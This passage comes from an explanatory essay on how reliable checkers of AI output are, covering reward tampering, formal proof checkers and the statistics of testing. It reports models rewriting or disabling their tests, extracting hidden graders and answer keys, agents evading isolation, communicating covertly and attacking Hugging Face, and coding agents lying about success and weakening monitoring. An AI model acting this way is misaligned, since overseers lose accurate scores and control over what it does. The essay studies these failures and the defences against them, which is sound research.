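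An agent with no extra feedback can still limit the damage by optimising less. Everitt and colleagues analyse *quantilisation*, in which the agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If one of 1,000 states is corrupt and rewards are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold of about 0.97 leaves at least 32 states. The agent then picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time and loses at most about 6% of the reward on average. The method is much less useful when truly high rewards are rare, because corrupt states may make up most of the states above the threshold.

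### Whether tampering is a separate problem

The corrupted-reward model also covers the boat race, since the lagoon is a state with a high observed reward and a true reward of zero. Other researchers had distinguished tampering with the reward process from gaming that leaves it alone, but Skalse and colleagues call that distinction "somewhat imprecise". They argue that if the state includes the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle prohibit it. For example, a reward function could give 1 for passing the tests and −1 for changing the test files. Editing the tests would then be a low-scoring behaviour like any other, and a reward function that didn't penalise it would be an ordinary bad proxy.

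That is mathematically correct, but the penalty works only if the agent can't also interfere with whatever detects the change. The distinction still helps developers decide what to repair. Locking the boat out of the scoring program would not have helped, because the points were the wrong thing to count. A better scoring rule doesn't help either if the agent can overwrite the score. The distinction also affects which records a developer can trust afterwards. Saved outputs can be rescored with a better checker after ordinary gaming, but if the agent has tampered with the system, those outputs and the logs may themselves be false.

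### Training with a grader the model can overwrite

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them edit the function that ran the tests. The prompts didn't suggest editing it. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

Both models went through the same three phases in all five repetitions. For about the first ten steps they often rewrote the tests, but the new tests included checks that their own programs failed. They then mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, but the new versions checked nothing, and this behavior came to dominate training. Gupta and Joshi report that Phi-4-mini ended up tampering with the tests 99.9% of the time, and that it solved only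 1.2% of the problems when it couldn't change the tests.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to tampering because honest work earned too little reward. When they switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to tampering. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to tampering. They suggest that the honest attempts in the middle phase also taught the models what a passing output looks like, but these experiments don't test that.

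The GRPO formula helps explain why training reinforces tampering more when honest passes are scarce. If one response in a group of eight passes by tampering and the other seven fail, the tampering response has an advantage of +2.65. Its advantage falls to +1 if three of the others pass honestly, and to zero if all seven do, where training no longer favours tampering.

Models that can access their grader don't always tamper with it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the file that stated the puzzle and the file that tested the answer. Under reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to tamper, and the other six got better at the puzzles.

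Earlier training affected both whether models tampered and how. One 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone changed the target to a number it could reach. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model disabled the test instead. It had first trained on worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, a few of which contained hacks because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. In a further experiment with 2,000 worked examples, hacks in 5% of them were enough to make most of the small models tested start tampering, and the models started sooner when the share was higher.

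Both experiments made tampering unusually easy. Wu and Tang call theirs a stress test and say that production systems don't normally give a model write access to its evaluator. The experiments are better evidence about what training does once tampering is possible than about how often models will get past barriers to tampering.

### Recent cases

Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 METR report in which a model cheated in 80% of its attempts at a task. When METR asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. Asking it not to cheat left the rate at 80%, and asking it not to "reward hack" lowered it to 70%. Differences of this size could be due to chance if there were few attempts per prompt, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating. The scoring relied on the model keeping to intended methods, so a high score on this task was weak evidence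 of skill.

In METR's 2026 cases, the checker was supposed to be hidden from the model. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of MirrorCode, in part through elaborate efforts to extract the grading criteria from the testing software. GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions on one task to expose a hidden test suite, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. According to Rogero, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup.

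METR had been trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes in half of its attempts. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. METR didn't consider the results a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

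BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Models can search freely, on the assumption that they won't find the answer key. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answers online and decoded them. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones in independent runs. In the two successful runs, a correct answer didn't show that the model could have found it by research. Two answers hardly change the average on a large benchmark, but someone who saw only the scores couldn't have known that there were just two.

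The most serious failure of isolation came in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face. The evaluation was supposed to isolate the agents from outside systems and from one another. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR's account suggests that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

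Rogero, citing a presentation about the incident, writes that OpenAI's models had already been exploiting an internal software management system for over two months. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the access, fixed the faults and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Once agents can share what they find, their results are no longer independent tests, and a passing score is weak evidence of what one agent could do alone.

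Models also interfere with oversight outside tests. The research organisation Transluce examined records of real coding sessions and found high rates of lying about success and of weakening monitoring or review. Nearly 2% of the sessions in one collection contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

### Remedies and the checkers they add

Of the common remedies, only isolation could remove tampering altogether. If the generator can neither change nor read the checker, the verdict again depends only on the output. The developer must still handle the checker's ordinary and exploitable errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, making the graders in Thaman's benchmark harder to exploit cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks.

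But a barrier is also a kind of checker, because it permits some actions and blocks others and can be wrong about either. When the developers of Qwen blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. When agents can communicate, one agent's success may let all of them through.

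Hiding tests keeps a system from reading them but doesn't prevent tampering, and the tests stay hidden only if they are isolated from the system. Even with perfect isolation, the checker's verdicts can reveal information about the tests. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and the checker reports whether each guess is too high or too low, ten guesses are enough to find it. A developer can slow the leak by limiting the number of submissions or returning less detail, but this also leaves a system that is making honest attempts with less feedback to learn from.

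Inspecting how a model reached its result can catch copied answers, which checking the output alone cannot. In June 2026, Cursor, a company that makes coding software, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as the result of finding a known fix. These solutions may be acceptable to someone who only wants the bugs fixed, but a measure of programming skill should count only the other 37%.

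However, the 63% figure comes from another checker, the reviewer, which can also make mistakes. If the reviewer caught every copied fix but also flagged 30% of original ones, the true share of copied fixes would be 47%. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model detector of coding hacks that scored only 0.63 out of 1 on a combined measure of misses and false alarms, even when it could compare ten attempts. A checker also needs accurate records, and a model with enough access may be able to alter those too.

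Two training methods add a checker to the reward. Wu and Tang used a model's internal activations to estimate how much each attempt resembled a shortcut, and reinforced attempts less when the estimate was high. Gupta and Joshi report that this method cut Phi-4-mini's tampering rate from 99.9% to 24.9%, while the share of problems it could solve honestly rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler.

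*Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained models on Khalifa's puzzles with an additional reward learned from demonstrations. Although 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks, the models tampered very little and were nearly as accurate as models trained on the true reward. The researchers don't claim that this always prevents hacking. Both methods train the generator against the added checker, which may also have exploitable errors.

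A developer can also separate the roles, so that the system doing the task doesn't choose the tests, judge complaints about them or control the records. A separate auditor can then recheck a random sample of the results, including ones that raised no suspicion. This adds checkers, but someone still has to trust the last one. Everitt's condition suggests this could work when at least one checker is known to be out of the generator's reach or a majority are sound. Several copies of one model may meet neither requirement if they share blind spots or can exchange messages.

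If a model can earn credit for a justified report that a task is impossible or a test is broken, it has less to gain by tampering, because tampering is no longer the only way to get a reward on a task with no honest solution. Wu and Tang's results with easier problems suggest that this could help, as does Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' finding that a quit command reduced gaming by some of the models they tested. But a model could learn to report hard tasks as impossible, so someone has to check the reports too.

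## What exact checkers guarantee and what they leave open

A chain of checkers has to end with one that nothing else checks. The best choice for this last checker is one with a proven upper bound on its error rate, whatever the generator submits. Such checkers exist for some tasks, but the bound only covers errors in judging one exactly defined property, which may not be what people want from the output.

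### Freivalds' test

Suppose a system multiplies two n × n tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, and reports that their product is C. Redoing the multiplication by the usual method takes about n³ steps. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster test. After the system has reported C, the checker draws a column r of n random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This requires three multiplications of a matrix by a column, or about 3n² steps in total.

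If C is correct, the two results always agree, so β is 1. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The wrong product passes only if every row of Dr is zero. Row i of Dr is that nonzero entry times the jth number in r, plus terms that don't involve the jth number. Whatever those other terms add up to, a 0 and a 1 in position j give different totals, so at most one of the totals can be zero. The checker picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2.

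For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the system reports 51 instead of 50, the column (1, 0) gives (19, 43) on both sides, so the check misses the error. The column (0, 1) gives (22, 50) on one side and (22, 51) on the other, which exposes it. Two of the four possible columns of 0s and 1s expose the error.

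After 20 rounds, each with a new random column, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the 20 rounds take about 6 billion steps, compared with a trillion for redoing the multiplication.

Once the system has committed to C, each round's verdict depends only on that round's random column, so the rounds are independent. Every wrong product has at most a one-half chance of passing each round, so the check has no blind spot like those that judges share. Under the odds rule, passing 20 rounds multiplies the odds of correctness by at least a million. Even if only one product in 1,000 is correct, a product that passes all 20 is 99.9% likely to be right.

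A system that knows r in advance can cheat. If r is (0, 1), it can put any numbers in the first column of C and still pass the check. A developer who reuses the same random numbers throughout training, perhaps to make the run reproducible, could lose the guarantee. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee, but by a calculable amount. With 20 fresh rounds for each attempt, a system that submits a million wrong products has up to a 61% chance of getting at least one accepted. Forty rounds reduce this to about one in a million.

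### Answers that are easy to check

Blum and Kannan extended the idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker tests a program's output on one input and may run the program on other inputs to do so. It must almost always accept if the program is correct on every input, and almost always reject if the output being tested is wrong, regardless of how the program works.

One example is a checker for programs that decide whether two networks are the same except for the labels on their points. Suppose the program answers that they are different. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and runs the program again to compare the shuffled copy with the first network. If the networks are different, a correct program can always tell whether the copy came from the first. If they are the same, the copy doesn't show which one it came from, so the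 program gives the wrong answer half the time. As with Freivalds' test, after 20 rounds a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing.

Other programs can supply evidence along with the answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011) call these *certifying algorithms*. For example, a program might report that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and supply the equation 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 as evidence. The checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. This check uses no random numbers and never accepts a wrong answer, even if the program found the equation by guessing.

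### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its *kernel*, a relatively small program, tests whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and earlier steps. The person or model that writes the proof doesn't need to be reliable, because the kernel rejects invalid steps. A user still has to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on, and that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

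Pollack, in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), separates two questions that users can easily confuse. The first is whether a file contains a valid derivation, which a sceptic can check mechanically with a simple checker of their own. The second is whether the formal theorem means what people take it to mean, which requires human judgment.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that machine-checked proofs would never earn the trust that ordinary mathematics does. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, discussing it and using the result in other work, and that nobody would do this with long, tedious proofs about software. They also pointed out that a programmer's requirements begin as something informal, so the step to a formal specification can't be formal. Fetzer (1988) replied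 in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that social acceptance doesn't make a proof valid, but added that no proof can guarantee how a physical machine will behave.

Small kernels have largely resolved the objection about tedium, since a computer's reliability doesn't drop when a proof is long and dull. The objection about the informal step is still serious.

### Bugs in the checker

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. The worst bugs let someone prove "False", a statement that is false by definition. Every other statement follows from "False", so anything can then be proved.

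Lean's developers fixed two bugs of this kind in July 2026. The release notes for Lean (2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting that bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in simpler ways.

The other bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that it passed both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker. Nanoda did not share the kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. According to the notes for the next release of Lean, the kernel bug was exploitable even when proofs were checked with comparator, the recommended tool for proofs from untrusted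 authors.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix an hour later. They also promised more testing and more independent kernels. Independent kernels help, but the chance that two of them both fail on a random proof is a poor estimate of the risk from an opponent who knows a flaw in each.

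In September the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as checked. It exploited a fault outside Lean's kernel, in a function that extracts part of a piece of text. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers have patched it.

People found and reported these three flaws, but models can also find such flaws during training. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof-search command report success without the usual kernel check. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. They show that a published result included false acceptances, though three proofs don't establish that training taught the model to look for the bug.

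Bugs like these reduce a kernel's adversarial reliability far more than its average-case reliability, because an honest author is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. But everyone agrees on what a kernel should do, so once someone finds such a bug, nobody disputes that it is a bug.

### The specification gap

Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts lists and accepts one only with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The kernel is right to accept the proof, but the program is useless. The *specification gap* is the difference between the property a checker tests and the true objective, and it remains even if the checker never errs about that property. The developer can close the gap here by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

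In mathematics, the gap between a claim and what the checker verifies usually arises when someone translates the claim into formal language. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, half of them true, and can prove every true one. Suppose also that 5% of the false claims are translated into formal statements weak enough to be provable. Even a perfect kernel then accepts 500 true claims and 25 false ones, a precision of 95.2%. If only 1% of the claims are true, it accepts 10 true claims and about 50 false ones, and precision falls to 17%.

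Gupta and Joshi report 84.5% precision for a system that automatically translated answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them. Kernel errors are so rare that translation errors presumably account for most of the remaining 15.5%. If half the answers were correct to begin with, this precision would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 5.5, compared with a million for Freivalds' test after 20 rounds.

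Sets of test problems for theorem-proving models contain many such mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five of these benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a mechanical proof of a fault. These figures overstate how common distinct errors are, because the researchers counted 13 overlapping versions of the benchmarks separately. Many of the warnings may also be harmless. Half of the 398 proven faults came from one benchmark, ProverBench, which declared statements as axioms, so a model can "prove" them by citing them. The largest benchmark, FormalMath, had 141 proven faults among 5,560 problems.

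Some of the faults come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines 2/0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without warning. Other statements have conditions that contradict each other. One CombiBench problem was about the smallest period of a repeating sequence, and its formal version ruled out every smaller period, including zero. Every sequence trivially repeats with period zero, so no sequence could meet the condition. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a model could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

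Such faults distort scores in both directions. The researchers corrected 20 problems that had proven faults and were impossible as written. Two models that had solved none of the originals then solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. On another benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the scores.

A formal statement that is too weak can go unnoticed until a model finds an easy proof of it. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system, proved a formal version of Problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than the question Erdős had in mind. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system produced a trivial proof. Aristotle met the specification it was given, so it is debatable whether this counts as gaming, but the checker's acceptance of the proof didn't settle Erdős's question.

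People can look for these mistakes without reading the proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites work by Kallel and El Louadi on another set of AI-written results, in which the statements a person had to audit were a small fraction of what the kernel checked. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) lists each condition of a Lean theorem beside the matching assumption in the original paper and flags any condition the paper doesn't state. One of its examples has about 26,000 lines of Lean, but the author needs to examine only the listed conditions and the definitions behind them.

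The comparison is hard to automate. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to find mismatches in a set of 92 problems, it caught 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Such a check could save a human reviewer some time but can't replace one. *FormalProofBench* (2026) instead had at least one person other than the contributor review each problem, its written proof and its formal statement.

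### Test suites

A test suite checks exactly how code behaves on the inputs it tries, but it usually guarantees nothing about other inputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, an attacker that could revise its attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 18.4% when it had a single attempt. On R2E-Gym, another set of coding tasks, the rate was at least 25.0%.

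These figures measure adversarial reliability by counting the tasks for which the attacker found a wrong patch that passes. They are probably too low, because a better attacker would find such patches for more of the tasks. They differ from α, which is the share of ordinary wrong patches that pass.

More tests don't always help. When language models wrote extra tests to catch wrong patches that had been passing, 61.9% of those tests wrongly rejected the reference patch. Relying on them would let fewer wrong patches pass but would also reject correct ones.

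Choosing test inputs at random doesn't give a guarantee like Freivalds'. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 300 random tests will miss the fault about 5% of the time. If it fails on one input in a billion, 300 tests will almost certainly miss it. Freivalds' test works because matrix arithmetic spreads any error, however small, so that at least half of the possible columns reveal it, whereas a mistake in ordinary software can affect only a single input.

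### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. *Studying proof data with proof theory* notes that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

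For a result without a Lean proof, publication shows only that the model produced the argument and that OpenAI considered it worth releasing. Neither check has a known error rate, and OpenAI warned that some of these results could be wrong. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, which invalidated the main argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised another 14 manuscripts, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that is not an estimate of the error rate because it counts only problems found within days.

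A Lean proof establishes much more, but only about the formal statement. A reader who wants to rely on the paper still has to know whether its theorem means the same as the formal statement, and whether its written argument is valid, since the Lean proof might use a different argument.

That seems to have happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI released the solution with a Lean proof in September, and Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) then compared OpenAI's paper with the code and found that the code often imposes stronger conditions. In Lemma 8.6, for example, the Lean version needs control of one more derivative of the input to reach the same conclusion about the output.

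Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led that study, doesn't think the problem is fatal. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, he believes the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem is as reliable as the kernel and the formal statement, but a referee still needs to check the written proof.

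Outside mathematicians have been able to check only a small part of the October release. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant and noted that only one of those had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, among those without Lean proofs. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. This would give outsiders some idea of the base rate, although reported failures are different from wrong proofs presented as correct.

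Unreadable papers make the remaining work harder. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If a result has a Lean proof, readers can start with the statement and put off understanding the argument, but without one they have to rely on the argument, even when it is as hard to follow as this one.

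OpenAI had taken a more cautious approach in August, when it announced solutions to ten open problems with Lean proofs of all ten. Quartz (2026) concluded that every step was fully verified because the proofs did not contain the word "sorry", which marks an unfinished step in Lean. The absence of "sorry" is good evidence against gaps in a proof, but it does not guarantee that the result is correct, since Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did not contain it either.

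### Whether formal verification ends specification gaming

Gupta and Joshi cite a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal that argues that training with verifiable rewards effectively eliminates reward hacking, because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. This argument assumes that the checker accepts only valid proofs, that the model can't alter the checker or the statement being proved, and that the statement captures what people want.

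The first premise is nearly true of an up-to-date proof checker, despite the bugs of 2026. The second depends on isolation, because a model that can add an axiom to the file or write its own theorem statement can pass the check without exploiting a bug in the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend banning axioms from problem files and restricting which proof commands a model may use. The third premise depends on the task.

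| Task | What an exact checker can test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two matrices | C equals AB | Nothing, if the user wanted that product |
| Sort a list | The output is in order and has the same items | Speed and memory use |
| Prove a conjecture | The formal statement has a valid proof | Whether the statement matches the conjecture |
| Fix a software bug | The program passes the tests | Its behaviour on other inputs |
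| Summarise an article | The summary has the right format and length | Whether it is accurate and useful |

A complete specification exists when people can say exactly what they want in terms of the output itself, as with a matrix product, the factors of a number or a timetable with no clashes. Experts can usually agree on a formal statement of a conjecture, and once they have checked it, they can use it for every attempted proof. Software is harder to specify because people care about much more than the output. In one case, a tester found two faults in a program with a Lean proof of correctness, although the proven code itself had no errors. An attacker could have used one fault to make the program stop responding, which the specification didn't cover. The other was a memory error in the supporting software, which the proof assumed was correct.

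Nobody has a complete specification for a useful summary, sound medical advice or an honest answer. A developer can still prove a narrower property, such as that a medical program never recommends more than a stated maximum dose. That proof would rule out one kind of harm, but a model rewarded only for staying within the maximum could earn its reward by never recommending the drug.

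## How a checker's reliability can be known

For summaries, medical advice and most ordinary software, there is no proven limit on how often a checker accepts wrong outputs. Anyone who claims a value of α for such a checker has to estimate it, usually by giving the checker outputs known to be wrong and counting how many it accepts.

### The rule of three

A tester who sees no false acceptances among n independent wrong outputs can conclude with 95% confidence that the checker's false acceptance rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A checker that accepts each wrong output with probability α rejects all n with probability (1 − α)^n, which is 5% when α is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 wrong outputs the bound is 1%, and showing a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 wrong outputs. A single false acceptance raises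 the bound to about 4.7/n, and ten raise it to about 17/n.

A measured α of zero therefore means little without the sample size. If a test on MATH-500 included 250 wrong answers and the checker accepted none, α could still be 1.2%. At a base rate of 1%, 99% precision requires an α of about 1 in 11,000. To confirm a rate that low, the tester would need about 33,000 wrong outputs.

The test also fails many checkers that meet the claimed α. If the claim is 1 in 10,000, a checker with an actual α of 1 in 30,000 still has a 63% chance of failing by accepting at least one of the 30,000 wrong outputs. To pass nine times out of ten, a checker would need an α of about 1 in 285,000.

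### Why testing runs out

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Software at that limit fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies until one failed would take 114 years.

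Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of the 23 bugs.

Butler and Finelli also examined systems that run several separately written versions of a program and take a vote. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low. In an earlier experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

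The same applies to a pair of checkers. If each has an α of 1 in 1,000 and their errors are independent, their joint α is one in a million. But if a tester tries 3,000 wrong outputs and none passes both checkers, the result supports only the claim that the joint α is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding checkers may lower α, but showing that it is as low as one in a million requires testing millions of wrong outputs.

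Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also argued that testing alone can't establish very high reliability. A clean record is weak evidence of such reliability. Someone who starts by treating every value of α as equally likely, and then sees the checker reject n wrong outputs, should give a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half, to it rejecting the next n as well. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability one can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

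### What prior evidence can add

Few engineers begin with no idea of how good a system is. Suppose a proof or a design review justifies 90% confidence that a checker never accepts a wrong output of the relevant kind, and the checker then rejects 3,000 wrong outputs in a row. If the checker is imperfect, with some false acceptance rate α, the chance that it accepts the next wrong output is

0.1 × α(1 − α)^3000 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − α)^3000).

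This chance is largest when α is close to 1 in 3,000, and even then it is only about 1 in 76,000. Someone who started by treating every α as equally likely would put the chance at about 1 in 3,000. The prior evidence therefore makes the estimate about 25 times lower than the test alone could, but only if the 90% is justified.

Engineers have tried to justify such figures with better arguments about design. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, base reliability estimates on a structured argument for a system's safety combined with models of how it fails. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing the system from the start so that formal verification is tractable. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research sponsored by the UK Ministry of Defence, concludes that reliability estimates don't suit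 all software but help to manage risk where they do.

This reply works much better for some checkers than for others. A proof checker has a small kernel and an agreed definition of correct behaviour, so it is reasonable to believe that it is very probably near-perfect. Nobody has a comparable argument for a language-model judge, and such judges are known to have approved empty or meaningless answers, which is evidence that they are not near-perfect.

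The rule of three also assumes independent tests. If 30,000 wrong outputs are variations on 300 mistakes, and the checker treats all variations of a mistake alike, the test gives only as much evidence as about 300 independent outputs, and the bound on α rises from 0.01% to 1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors who use prior evidence don't need this assumption.

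### An estimate belongs to one generator

Even a very large test measures α only for the kinds of wrong output it contains. Han therefore recommends testing a checker on the generator's own errors rather than on artificial errors or another model's. He cites a study in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

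*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a checker's reliability depends on which model wrote the solution. The study used 15 language models both to solve problems and to check the solutions without reference answers. To compare generators fairly, it measured rejection rates on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. This is the rise in α from 0.32 to 0.83 mentioned earlier. The pattern held in three subject areas and for nearly every checker.

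Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other errors visible on the surface. Stronger models more often made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. When Zhou and colleagues had a separate language model look for surface errors, it found fewer in the stronger models' work.

At the higher α, the checker is almost useless. If 90% of the stronger model's solutions are correct, at most 91.6% of the solutions it accepts are correct.

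β changes too, mostly with the difficulty of the task. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that wrongful rejections rose from 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% on the hardest. Checkers often solved a problem themselves and compared the results, so on hard problems they rejected correct answers that differed from their own wrong ones.

Zhou compares different models rather than following one model through training. Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has directly measured whether a generator produces more exploitable false acceptances as reinforcement learning proceeds. The nearest evidence they report comes from training against a list of medical criteria. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training, but there was no such trend under a strong judge. That share can grow even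 if α stays the same, because real improvements become rarer once the model has made the easy ones. Either way, the weak judge's approval was less reliable evidence of improvement at the end of training than at the start.

An estimate has no fixed period of validity, and it can hold indefinitely if the generator, the checker and the mix of tasks all stay the same. But a small share of unfamiliar wrong outputs can raise α as much as a small share built to pass. If 1% of the generator's wrong outputs are now of a kind absent from the test, an α of 1 in 10,000 could have become about 1%, if the checker passes all of them. A small KL divergence from the tested model does not rule this out. One kind of wrong output can grow from one in a million to one in 100 of all wrong outputs while the distribution of wrong outputs diverges from the old one by only about 0.08 nats. A developer who needs a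 very low α should therefore repeat the test after any further training.

### Who checks the labels

A tester who needs 30,000 wrong outputs has to know that they are wrong. Butler and Finelli noted that someone must decide whether each answer from the program under test is right, which often takes longer than running the program. When a checker is being tested, those decisions come from a second checker, such as a reference answer, a person or a stronger model, and the tester needs to know how reliable that second checker is too.

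Suppose that 1% of the outputs labelled wrong are correct. A checker that accepts 90% of correct outputs (β = 0.9) and no wrong ones (α = 0) would accept 0.9% of the sample, so its error rate would appear to be 90 times a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000. The tester can correct this by re-examining the roughly 270 accepted outputs.

The opposite mistake is harder to repair, because a wrong output labelled correct never enters the sample. If the labeller and the checker both accept the same 2% of wrong outputs, the test leaves out exactly the outputs on which the checker fails. The checker may then reject all 30,000 remaining wrong outputs even though its α is 2%.

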